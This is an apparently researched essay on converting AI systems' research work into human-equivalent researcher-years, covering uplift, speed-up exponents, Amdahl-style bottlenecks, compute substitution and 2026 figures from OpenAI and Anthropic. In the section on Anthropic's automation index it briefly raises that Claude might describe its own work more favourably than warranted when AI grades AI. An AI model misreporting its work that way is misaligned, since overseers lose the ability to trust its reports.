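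Dividing by the wrong wage does little harm if the same wage is used for people and machines, because the forecast depends on proportional increases. Suppose we replaced the laboratory's $1 million per researcher-year with $100,000, a rough estimate of a graduate's earnings. The agents would then count as 2,000 effective researchers instead of 200, but the 1,000 people would count as 10,000, so AI labour would still add 20%.

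The comparison also requires converting the laboratory's other research spending, including the chips it uses for experiments, because a series like the one behind the benchmark would count all of it. If those chips cost another $2 billion a year, the laboratory would have 3,000 effective researchers before counting any AI labour, and the 200 from its agents would add about 7% instead of 20%. Davidson's 11% growth rate for AI research came from counting papers, which follow the number of people more closely than they follow spending. His comparison therefore used different measures for the two sides even before AI labour was included.

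The number of effective researchers is also less certain than a figure like 4.3% suggests. In the 2017 draft, Bloom and his co-authors estimated that doubling the density of computer chips about every two years takes more than 75 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the version that the American Economic Review published, they lowered the estimate to more than 18 times as many.

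### Uplift and speed-up

Uplift comes closest to the definition of a human-equivalent researcher-year because it measures AI's contribution in extra researchers. If a laboratory with AI achieves as much as it would with U times as many researchers and no AI, AI adds (U − 1) researcher-years for each human one. U is hard to measure because no laboratory can hire several hundred extra researchers just for a comparison, so the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign tasks to people with or without AI, or from asking staff.

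Both sources usually measure something narrower than U. Experiments tend to cover tasks with a clear end, such as fixing a software bug, and provide little evidence about deciding what to study. Surveys depend on people's impressions, which can be badly wrong. Kwa recalls a METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

People also give different answers depending on whether they imagine having more colleagues or working faster. Kwa distinguishes parallel uplift, which is like having X times as many researchers, from serial uplift, which is like having every researcher do everything X times as fast. Parallel uplift is the right measure for counting researcher-years. Serial uplift is worth more for the same X, because a larger staff would duplicate more work and spend more time waiting for each other.

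A common way to relate the two is

speed-up = uplift^λ, or equivalently uplift = speed-up^(1/λ)

where λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make research go twice as fast. With λ at 0.5, it takes four times as many. The invented laboratory's speed-up of 1.2 then corresponds to an uplift of 1.2², or 1.44, which adds 440 researcher-years. Reading 1.2 directly as uplift would give only 200.

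The count should use the larger figure because Davidson did not discount human researcher-years for duplication. Measuring AI labour by how much it speeds up research would apply that discount only to AI labour.

Counting uplift exaggerates the immediate effect of a sudden addition, since 440 newcomers would get in each other's way from the start. A forecaster could instead raise each year's total labour, human and AI together, to the power λ before adding up the years, but would then also have to multiply the typical growth rate by λ. In this version, the laboratory's output for the year counts as 1.2 times what it would have been without AI, instead of 1.44 times. If the uplift lasts and the workforce keeps growing steadily, both versions eventually give the same number of extra trials, but counting uplift adds them sooner.

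The result is very sensitive to λ. At 0.7, the same speed-up of 1.2 adds about 300 researcher-years, and at 0.3 it adds about 840. Small errors in the speed-up also produce larger errors in the result. With λ at 0.5, a speed-up of 1.15 adds about 320 researcher-years and a speed-up of 1.25 adds about 560. Measuring speed-up that precisely is hard because it requires estimating how fast the laboratory would have progressed without AI, while its staff and its supply of chips were also changing.

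The square root comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and uses it to model how AI systems will automate AI research. At the beginning of 2026, the model's website gave a median uplift for coding at leading AI companies of 1.6, as if they had 1.6 times as many software engineers. One of the forecasters later corrected this to 1.8 in an online discussion and confirmed that it was a parallel figure, whose square root gives the serial one. The two values imply that coding went about 1.26 or 1.34 times as fast. Both are estimates, not measurements, and cover only coding rather than research as a whole. *AI Futures Model* (2025) warns that only some of its parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

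Even the AI Futures Project does not always use "uplift" in the same way. An August 2026 update from the group describes coding uplift as the "speedup factor due to AI assistance" and gives a central estimate of 2 from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. If that means twice as many engineers, it adds 1,000 engineer-years for every 1,000 people. If it means engineers who work twice as fast, the square root rule converts it to an uplift of 4, which adds 3,000. Anyone who takes an uplift from a published source should check which of the two it describes before adding it to the count.

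Other forecasts use much lower exponents. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, implies an exponent on labour of between about 0.1 and 0.35, partly because the model attributes much of the progress to chips. With chips held fixed, a speed-up of 1.2 would correspond to between about 680 and about 5,200 extra researchers, so a measured speed-up hardly narrows down the number of researchers when λ is this small.

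A single exponent may also be wrong for large changes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible for every doubling of the number of researchers to speed up progress by the same proportion. In its example, people trying to improve a robot factory have to find an improvement, build it and test it before starting the next round, and extra staff cannot remove those steps. If this puts a ceiling on how much extra people can speed up progress, no human workforce could match a large enough speed-up, but the formula would still return a number of researchers. The formula is therefore safer for a speed-up of 1.2 than for a speed-up of 5.

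### A share of code is not a share of research

AI companies often report how much of their code AI systems write. Suppose that the figure for the invented laboratory is 80%. METR's simpler model offers a formula that seems to turn this into uplift:

uplift = 1/(1 − f)

Here f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so if f is 0.5, each of those tasks gets twice as many people as before. If f is 0.8, the uplift is 5, which gives the laboratory 4,000 extra researcher-years.

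That would be a mistake, because f is the share of all research work that AI does, and coding is only part of that work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI now does 80% of that coding, f is 0.4. The uplift is then 1.67, which adds about 670 researcher-years.

Even this smaller figure assumes that 80% of the lines represent 80% of the coding work. Suppose people used to write 100,000 lines a year. If they now write 20,000 and AI writes the other 80,000, AI's share of the code is 80%, and it has probably taken over a lot of work. Its share is also 80% if people still write 100,000 lines and AI adds 400,000 that hardly anyone uses, but then it has contributed very little.

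The total amount of code is more informative than AI's share of it. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate what this means for research, Kwa assumes that a researcher's output is

Y = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and nothing else changes, research output per person rises by a factor of M^β. With M at 8 and β at one half, this gives 2.83. The value of β is itself a rough guess, based on what people Kwa asked found reasonable.

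This formula assumes a fixed degree to which coding can substitute for other research work, so Kwa also tried different degrees. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers spend their extra time on other work. Eight times as much code then implies that coding became about 23 times faster per hour while its share of their time fell to 17%. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend 95% of their time coding, and coding is only 4.2 times faster per hour. Research output per person rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second. These results are close partly by coincidence, because the effect of substitution cancels, to a first approximation, when M is about 7.4. The estimate would depend more on the substitution assumption if the increase in code were much smaller or larger than eightfold.

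The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task. Adjusting for both effects, with a middle value of 1.83 for the extra lines, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 as a central estimate. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks one measurement can't support so large a conclusion. He suggests that useful code could really have increased by closer to 2.5 times than 8 times, in which case Kwa's formula would give about 1.6.

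All these estimates are serial, meaning that they measure how much more each researcher gets done. They must be converted using λ before they can be included in a count of researcher-years. With λ at 0.5, 2.83 becomes an uplift of 8. This equals the original increase in code only because β and λ are both 0.5, so it isn't evidence that eight times as much code is worth eight times as many researchers. With β at 0.3, the same increase in code would give an uplift of about 3.5.

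### Explaining the spread

Most of the hundredfold spread comes from running time, which does not measure research. The other answers range from 200 to 500, depending on how the same work is valued.

Dividing the $200 million that the laboratory spent on AI labour by the $1 million that a researcher costs per year gives 200 researcher-years. The tasks would have taken 500 researcher-years, so the laboratory paid only $400,000 for each researcher-year of task time. This lower price explains the whole gap between 200 and 500. Some of the saving may not be real, since the AI may have done some tasks that nobody would have paid a researcher to do.

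Whether task time and speed-up agree depends on how much of the AI work is counted. Adding 500 researchers to 1,000 gives an uplift of 1.5, and with λ at 0.5 the expected speed-up is the square root of that, 1.22, which is close to the measured 1.2. If supervision and low-value work reduce the 500 to 245, the uplift is only 1.245, and a speed-up of 1.2 would require λ to be about 0.83. A laboratory that measured both could use this comparison to check its value of λ, although a mismatch might instead mean that it had misjudged the value of the tasks.

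The spending and uplift conversions are best used together. Spending matches the way economists built the benchmark, and uplift is closer to what AI adds to research. When uplift gives the higher figure, part of the difference may be the value that any good tool provides beyond its price, and a forecaster should leave that part out, as with compilers. For the invented laboratory, the two conversions give a range from 200 researcher-years by spending to 440 by uplift, if the speed-up and the square root are both right.

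Spending is probably the easier of the two to obtain. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that companies could track. They consider the number of researchers, the uses of computing power and capital's share of research spending relatively straightforward. Tracking how researchers spend their time takes more work, and randomised comparisons of people and AI take much more. They also warn that benchmark scores, which make up most of the existing data, may not show how much AI systems help in real research.

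## How much do unautomated tasks and scarce compute reduce the count?

AI systems can do a great deal of some kinds of research work and none of others. A field with plenty of AI labour may still advance slowly because it has too few people for the remaining tasks or too little computing power for experiments. A forecaster has to reduce counts based on running time or finished tasks to account for these shortages, which a measured uplift already reflects.

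Suppose the 1,000 researchers in the invented laboratory spend half their time coding. AI systems then take over all of the coding and do a million researcher-years of it each year. If each project still needs the same amount of other work, and only people can do that work, the researchers can finish at most twice as many projects by spending all their time on it. The AI systems then add at most as much as 1,000 more researchers would.

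### Amdahl's law

This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. The limit has the same formula that METR's simpler model uses for uplift itself:

maximum uplift = 1/(1 − f)

Here f is again the fraction of research work that AI has taken over. Uplift reaches the limit only if AI labour for that work is free and unlimited.

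The limit is 2 if AI does half of the work, 10 if it does 90% and 100 if it does 99%. In doublings, the unit the forecast uses, these limits are 1, 3.3 and 6.6. Cumulative effort (R) would gain these doublings only gradually, and only if the uplift lasted. For comparison, growth of 11% a year gives about 2.4 doublings between 2020 and 2036.

In the formula, the limit depends only on how much work people still have to do, not on the number of AI systems. Small changes in that amount matter most when little is left. Automating the first half of all research doubles the limit from 1 to 2, while raising the automated share from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100. A forecaster who can't tell whether AI does 90% or 99% of the work is therefore unsure of the limit by a factor of ten.

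### How easily one task can make up for another

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but real laboratories can vary them somewhat. If code becomes very easy to produce, a laboratory might write five versions of a program and test them all instead of thinking hard about which one to write.

Economists measure this freedom by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which its use rises relative to the other's. At σ = 0, the proportions never change. At σ = 1, a laboratory buys just enough more of the cheaper input to keep each input's share of its budget the same. Below 1, the inputs are called complements, and the share spent on the input that stays expensive grows. Above 1, they are called substitutes, and the cheaper input's share grows.

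Jones's equation for research is a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output, with the same σ between all tasks. His θ, which sets how badly a shortage on one task holds up the others, gives σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a negative θ means a σ between 0 and 1. If AI supplies unlimited work on a fraction f of the tasks, those tasks drop out of his sum, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Spreading all the people over the remaining tasks then gives, for σ below 1,

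maximum uplift = (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows how the limit becomes less strict as σ rises. The last column uses the earlier example of the laboratory with 1,000 people, where AI does a million researcher-years on half of the tasks.

| σ | Limit at f = 50% | Limit at f = 90% | Limit at f = 99% | Researcher-years added by a million on half of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
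| 0.25 | 2.5 | 22 | 460 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million | 11,000 |
| 1 | none | none | none | 62,000 |
| Perfect substitutes | none | none | none | 1,000,000 |

Even where there is no limit, the AI work may count for much less than its full amount. At σ = 1, the million researcher-years count as only 62,000. But the reduction shrinks quickly as AI takes over more tasks. At σ = 0.5, the same million would add about 92,000 researcher-years if AI could do 90% of the tasks and about 925,000 if it could do 99%.

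(Jones describes Amdahl's law as the case θ = −1, which would be σ = 0.5. He is averaging the speeds of the parts, whereas σ here applies to the amount of work on each task. A project that needs its tasks in fixed amounts has σ = 0 in work and a harmonic mean in speeds, so both descriptions lead to 1/(1 − f).)

Jones argues that research tasks are strong complements. In a 2019 study, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ seemed to be negative in every field, with a median of about −1, or σ = 0.5. Jones also points out that computers have already vastly improved some research tasks. Inverting one large matrix for a regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

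Neither piece of evidence settles the value of σ for AI research. The 2019 study compared the contributions of different people, not those of people and machines. The history of computers is hard to interpret because each improvement covered a small part of the work. If regression arithmetic had been a tenth of an economist's job, making it free would have multiplied output by at most 1.2 at σ = 0.5 and at most 1.5 at σ = 0.75, too little in either case to expect an explosion in economics.

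The limits also change over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements but lets the share that only people can do shrink as technology improves. At σ = 0.5, each 1% fall in that share raises the limit by about 2%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway growth if automation advances quickly enough. A forecaster who reduces the count for bottlenecks therefore needs to project how f will change as well as estimate its current value.

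### Better machines or more tasks

Jones's paper distinguishes between AI getting better at the tasks it already does and AI taking on new ones. It assumes that people can do every research task and machines can do only some. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses a machine for a task if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. Jones then averages the machines' productivity across all their tasks, giving the most weight to the tasks they do badly.

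His examples start from official figures showing that wages make up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other OECD countries, with machines, buildings and materials making up the rest. He mostly uses θ = −1 and assumes that machines do half of the tasks at the start.

| Change in the machines | Research multiplied by at most | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely good at everything they already do | 2.25 | 1.2 |
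| The same, but only for the half of machine tasks that AI can do | 1.44 | 0.5 |
| No better than now, but able to do every task | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| Infinitely good, and able to take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Infinitely good, and able to take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 | 7.8 |

The results for infinitely good machines follow from the formula above if f is the share of spending that becomes unnecessary. When everything that machines do is free, two thirds of the old spending remains, so the formula gives (3/2)² = 2.25. When AI has also taken over 90% of people's tasks, one fifteenth remains, so it gives 15² = 225.

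The result for machines that can do every task but are no better than now looks surprisingly small for complete automation. In the example, machines do half of the tasks on a third of the budget, which implies that they do four times as much per dollar as people. That cost advantage limits how much it helps to replace the people with such machines. A forecaster should therefore ask how much it costs to have AI do a research task, as well as whether AI can do it.

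All these multiples count as uplift because Jones's equation makes progress proportional to the research budget, with no deduction for duplicated work. They could therefore go into a count of researcher-years without the conversion that a speed-up needs.

Jones also works out what a tenfold increase would take, a target he chose because growth accelerated by roughly that much in the Industrial Revolution. With θ = −1, the increase is impossible until machines take over about half of people's current research tasks, however good the machines are. If they take over 60%, their average productivity has to rise about a hundredfold, and at 80% it has to rise about tenfold. Even millions of brilliant AI researchers could not produce a tenfold increase if more than half of people's research tasks had to be done outside a computer.

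Applying this to AI research would require replacing Jones's starting values. He suggests using benchmarks that break research into pieces, such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in the 2025 results could complete 21% of these tasks. If every task took the same time, that would limit uplift to 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Newer systems would presumably do more. Replicating a paper also leaves out the choice of what to study, so the share of all research tasks that AI can do could be lower than the benchmark implies. Jones also warns that benchmarks usually report a plain average of correct answers, which overstates AI's ability when one failure can ruin a project.

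He expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but to have much less effect on fields that depend on physical experiments. Much of AI research is software design, but it also needs experiments, which run on computer chips.

### Experiments need chips

A researcher with an idea for training AI systems has to train one to find out whether the idea works, and that takes computing power, or compute. If a laboratory had a hundred times as much research labour but the same number of chips, much of that labour might be lost to waiting for results. But researchers with more time can also design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and learn more from small ones. How much the extra labour helps again depends on the size of σ, this time between research labour and compute.

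Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the spending of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list for the four companies add up to 25.) They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do, which leads to

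ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee should rise by σ%. The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Another version of the estimate takes as its second input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, the same research compute allows fewer such experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The economic model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero is the fixed-proportions case, in which adding labour without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

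The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages.

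Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each result. The first version has somewhat better data, but if it were right, accounting for the compute used to train the companies' main models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. The second version is more affected by a gap in the data. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, is therefore constant in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

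The measurement has another problem besides noise. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then only the number of employees can still vary in K/H once the regression controls for training compute. An estimate near zero shows that headcount did not respond to relative prices, given the size of the training runs, which is weak evidence about whether careful thought can replace a large experiment.

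The first estimate is also less stable than the second. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Because 0.89 is below 1, it would make labour and compute mild complements instead of strong substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks.

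Both versions are based on human labour, since Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. AI researchers might be better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which would increase the number of useful experiments without any new chips. If a laboratory can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this advantage constant.

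Work from 2026 does not settle the disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on compute as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* omits experiment compute from its model but notes that such compute could be a strong complement to labour.

### A joint trial for labour and compute

Davidson's joint trial would account for scarce compute by defining a trial as a 1% increase in L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is compute and α is the weight on labour. If α is 0.5 and compute is fixed, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies the joint input by 100^0.5, or 10. That is 3.3 doublings, or about 231 trials, compared with 6.6 doublings, or about 463 trials, when only labour is counted.

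This formula has σ = 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If labour and compute are equally important at the start, the same hundredfold rise in labour would multiply the input by about 35 at σ = 2.58 and by 7 at σ = 0.89. At σ = 0.5 it would only double the input, and at σ = 0 it would add nothing. The joint trial is a reasonable compromise for someone who cannot choose between the estimates, but it sets no limit on how far extra labour can raise the input.

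Compute for experiments may not stay fixed either, because AI researchers also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for experiments and treats a shortage of either as a possible bottleneck. If a laboratory obtained its hundredfold labour by moving half of its experiment chips to AI researchers, the joint input would rise 7.1-fold instead of tenfold.

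To use the joint trial, a forecaster would first have to choose α. One way is to use Davidson's conversion between researcher-years and compute. If one doubling of labour is worth X doublings of compute, then α = X/(1 + X). His preferred value of 5 gives an α of 0.83, so a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies the input by 46. Another way is to use labour's share of spending, which equals α when σ = 1 and the laboratory manages its budget well. With the two-thirds share that Jones uses for research in general, the same rise in labour multiplies the input by 22. The invented laboratory, which spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on experiment chips, has an α of one third, so its input rises only 4.6-fold. A constant α would also require these shares to stay the same over time, but the share going to wages fell in Whitfill and Wu's data.

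The forecaster would also have to decide whether to multiply total labour to date by total compute to date, each raised to its power, or to calculate the joint input for each year and add up the years. The two methods agree when both inputs grow steadily, but they differ after a sudden change. Suppose that a normal year adds 10% to every total, and that labour then jumps a hundredfold for one year. With α at 0.5, the result of the first method rises by a factor of 3.5 that year, while the result of the second only doubles. The growth equation behind Davidson's method supports adding up yearly inputs, because technology in that equation advances each year according to that year's research.

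The hardest part of a joint trial is the benchmark, which must be the typical growth of labour and computing together. Davidson's 4.3% series can't provide this because it already mixes staff with equipment.

A rough calculation that leaves out AI labour puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 14% if computing in an ordinary field grows only as fast as its staff, at 4.3% a year, and at about 7% if that computing doubles every two years. On Davidson's figures, the compute behind the largest AI system doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, and would double about 14 more times by 2036 if spending on the largest system reached $1 billion. The calculation gives compute and researcher-years equal weight (an α of 0.5), which makes about 34 past doublings of the joint input and 8 future ones.

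Instead of using the benchmark, a forecaster could look up what other ambitious projects needed before they succeeded, as Davidson suggests for researcher-years. For a joint trial, the forecaster would need records of the projects' machines as well as their staff, and some other measure of C for projects from before the computer age.

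## How much research labour do AI systems supply now?

Forecasters need figures from real laboratories to apply the formulas for converting AI work and the limits on what it can add. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI agents, sell them and use them in their own research. Their figures from 2026 support an uplift of roughly 1.3 to 4 at the leading companies. A reasonable central estimate is 2, which is equivalent to doubling the human staff. None of the figures measures uplift directly, so a forecaster has to convert each one, and the conversions add more uncertainty than the figures themselves.

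### Running time

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Converting the agents' running time into researcher-years would add 3.1 researcher-years for each human one, making the combined total 4.1 times the human total.

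eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reads the figure more cautiously, as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, which is different from the number of researchers they could replace. More and more of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, and this raises running time whether or not the extra agents achieve anything. The human side of the ratio is also broad, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

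Running time can greatly overstate how much research labour AI systems supply. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Over a year, they would run for 263 million hours, or about 131,000 researcher-years. Davidson started one of his projections from about 22,000 AI researchers, so a single company's agents would count as six times that workforce. If that count were close to correct, AI progress would have accelerated far more than even Anthropic claims.

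### Spending on tokens

OpenAI also reports how many tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, its researchers use. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

The spending conversion requires the average, which is at least $940 a day even if the bottom half of researchers used nothing. It is probably much higher, because a few people use so much. If usage is log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which often fits lopsided data like these), the average is about $3,800. A researcher who costs $1 million a year, as in the invented laboratory, costs $4,000 per working day. AI would then add between 0.24 and 0.94 researcher-years for each human one, an uplift of about 1.2 to 1.9.

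Combined with the running time of 3.1 agent-days per human day, this implies that an eight-hour agent-day costs roughly $300 to $1,200, or 8% to 30% of the cost of a researcher's day. If OpenAI spends its money sensibly, the last agent-day it buys is worth about that fraction of a researcher's day.

Both ends of the range depend on prices that OpenAI may not pay. If running the agents costs OpenAI half the customer price, the uplift is only 1.1 to 1.5. The customer price could still be the right one to use, since OpenAI could have sold the same computing power. A more basic problem is that researchers who don't pay for their own tokens may use them well past the point where they are worth the money.

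### Finished tasks and the help they needed

OpenAI has some of the data needed for the task-time conversion. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and sorted the requests by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

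How much human interventions reduce the count depends on how long they take. If a researcher spends five minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, nearly all of the six hours still count. If the researcher spends three hours finding out what went wrong, only half of them do. OpenAI counts interventions but doesn't time them. Its success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may include many of the harder ones. Even with those tasks included, the rates can't be converted into researcher-years without the total number of finished tasks.

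Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives one example with an estimate of how long a person would have taken. In April, the company's AI model Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by task time, Claude therefore did four researcher-years of work in a month on this one job. But Anthropic presents the job as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so it evidently did not think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. Four researcher-years is therefore an upper limit on their value, which could be much lower.

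The clearest sign of AI replacing people at OpenAI is that researchers ask each other for less help. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Questions also became less frequent in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they increased to match. Counting only people would miss the help that AI now provides. However, OpenAI does not estimate how many hours this saved, and a researcher who asks an agent instead of a colleague still spends time on the problem.

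### The share of research that Claude leads

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks this understates Claude's share, because its records miss some of what Claude wrote and because software generates some of the remaining lines automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Both figures cover only coding, which is one part of research. Code per engineer has also risen eightfold, but Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

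In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

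Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none was at level 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

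In the uplift formula, 1/(1 − f), f is the share of work that people no longer have to do. The index measures something else, so the uplift of 1.35 that comes from setting f to 26% could be too high or too low. People still supervise the 26%, so that part should add less than 26% to f. But they also save time on the much larger share where Claude only collaborates, which makes f larger.

An estimate therefore needs to say how much human time remains at each level. Suppose that supervising a task Claude leads takes 20% of the time the task used to take, and that AI saves nothing on the 10% of work below the collaborating level. The other 64% then decides the result:

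| Human time still needed when Claude collaborates | Human time needed overall | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the former time | 73% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 54% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 34% | 2.9 |

The percentages in the first column are invented, and Anthropic's index provides no way to choose between them. Changing the assumption about supervision matters less. With 60% in the first column, the uplift is 2.1 if supervision takes no time at all and 1.6 if it takes half of the former time. So the widely reported 26% contributes less to an estimate of uplift than the unreported savings on everything else. (All these uplifts are for tasks in fixed proportions, and would be higher otherwise.)

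The index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is good evidence that Claude now needs less direction, but it doesn't show that AI labour grew 26-fold. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 as soon as AI can do most of it from a general instruction. If many tasks were just short of that point in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved all of them at once, while saving people only a little more time than before.

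The grading is also open to doubt. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overrates AI work would push the index up in every period, which would distort the level more than the trend. But Claude might also describe its work more favourably as it gets better at writing convincing reports. To rule this out, people would have to rate a sample of the same tasks independently.

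### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic and OpenAI both find that agents do much more of the execution than of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's categories, which run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens. Tokens are an imperfect measure, because deciding which experiment to run may take a researcher a week of thought and only a sentence to write down, but the finding fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

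Anthropic tested execution by asking each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so 52 is not a multiplier for real training, and entering it as uplift would be a mistake. The test does show that AI can outperform people on a task with a fixed goal and a score, which is evidence about f.

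Anthropic tested models' research judgment using records of researchers working with Claude. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that let the model choose at every step would therefore lose many good decisions as well as avoid bad ones, and the test doesn't show which effect would be larger.

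Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and success was measured as the fraction of a known performance gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

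This project is small enough to run through three conversions:

- By running time, 800 hours is 0.4 researcher-years.
- By spending, $18,000 is about 0.02 researcher-years at $1 million each.
- By task time, the project is worth more than 0.04 researcher-years, the two weeks of human work that recovered 23%. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 97%, or whether they would have got there.

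The answers differ by a factor of 20 even for one project with complete records. If people would have needed half a year to reach 97%, task time would give the largest of the three answers.

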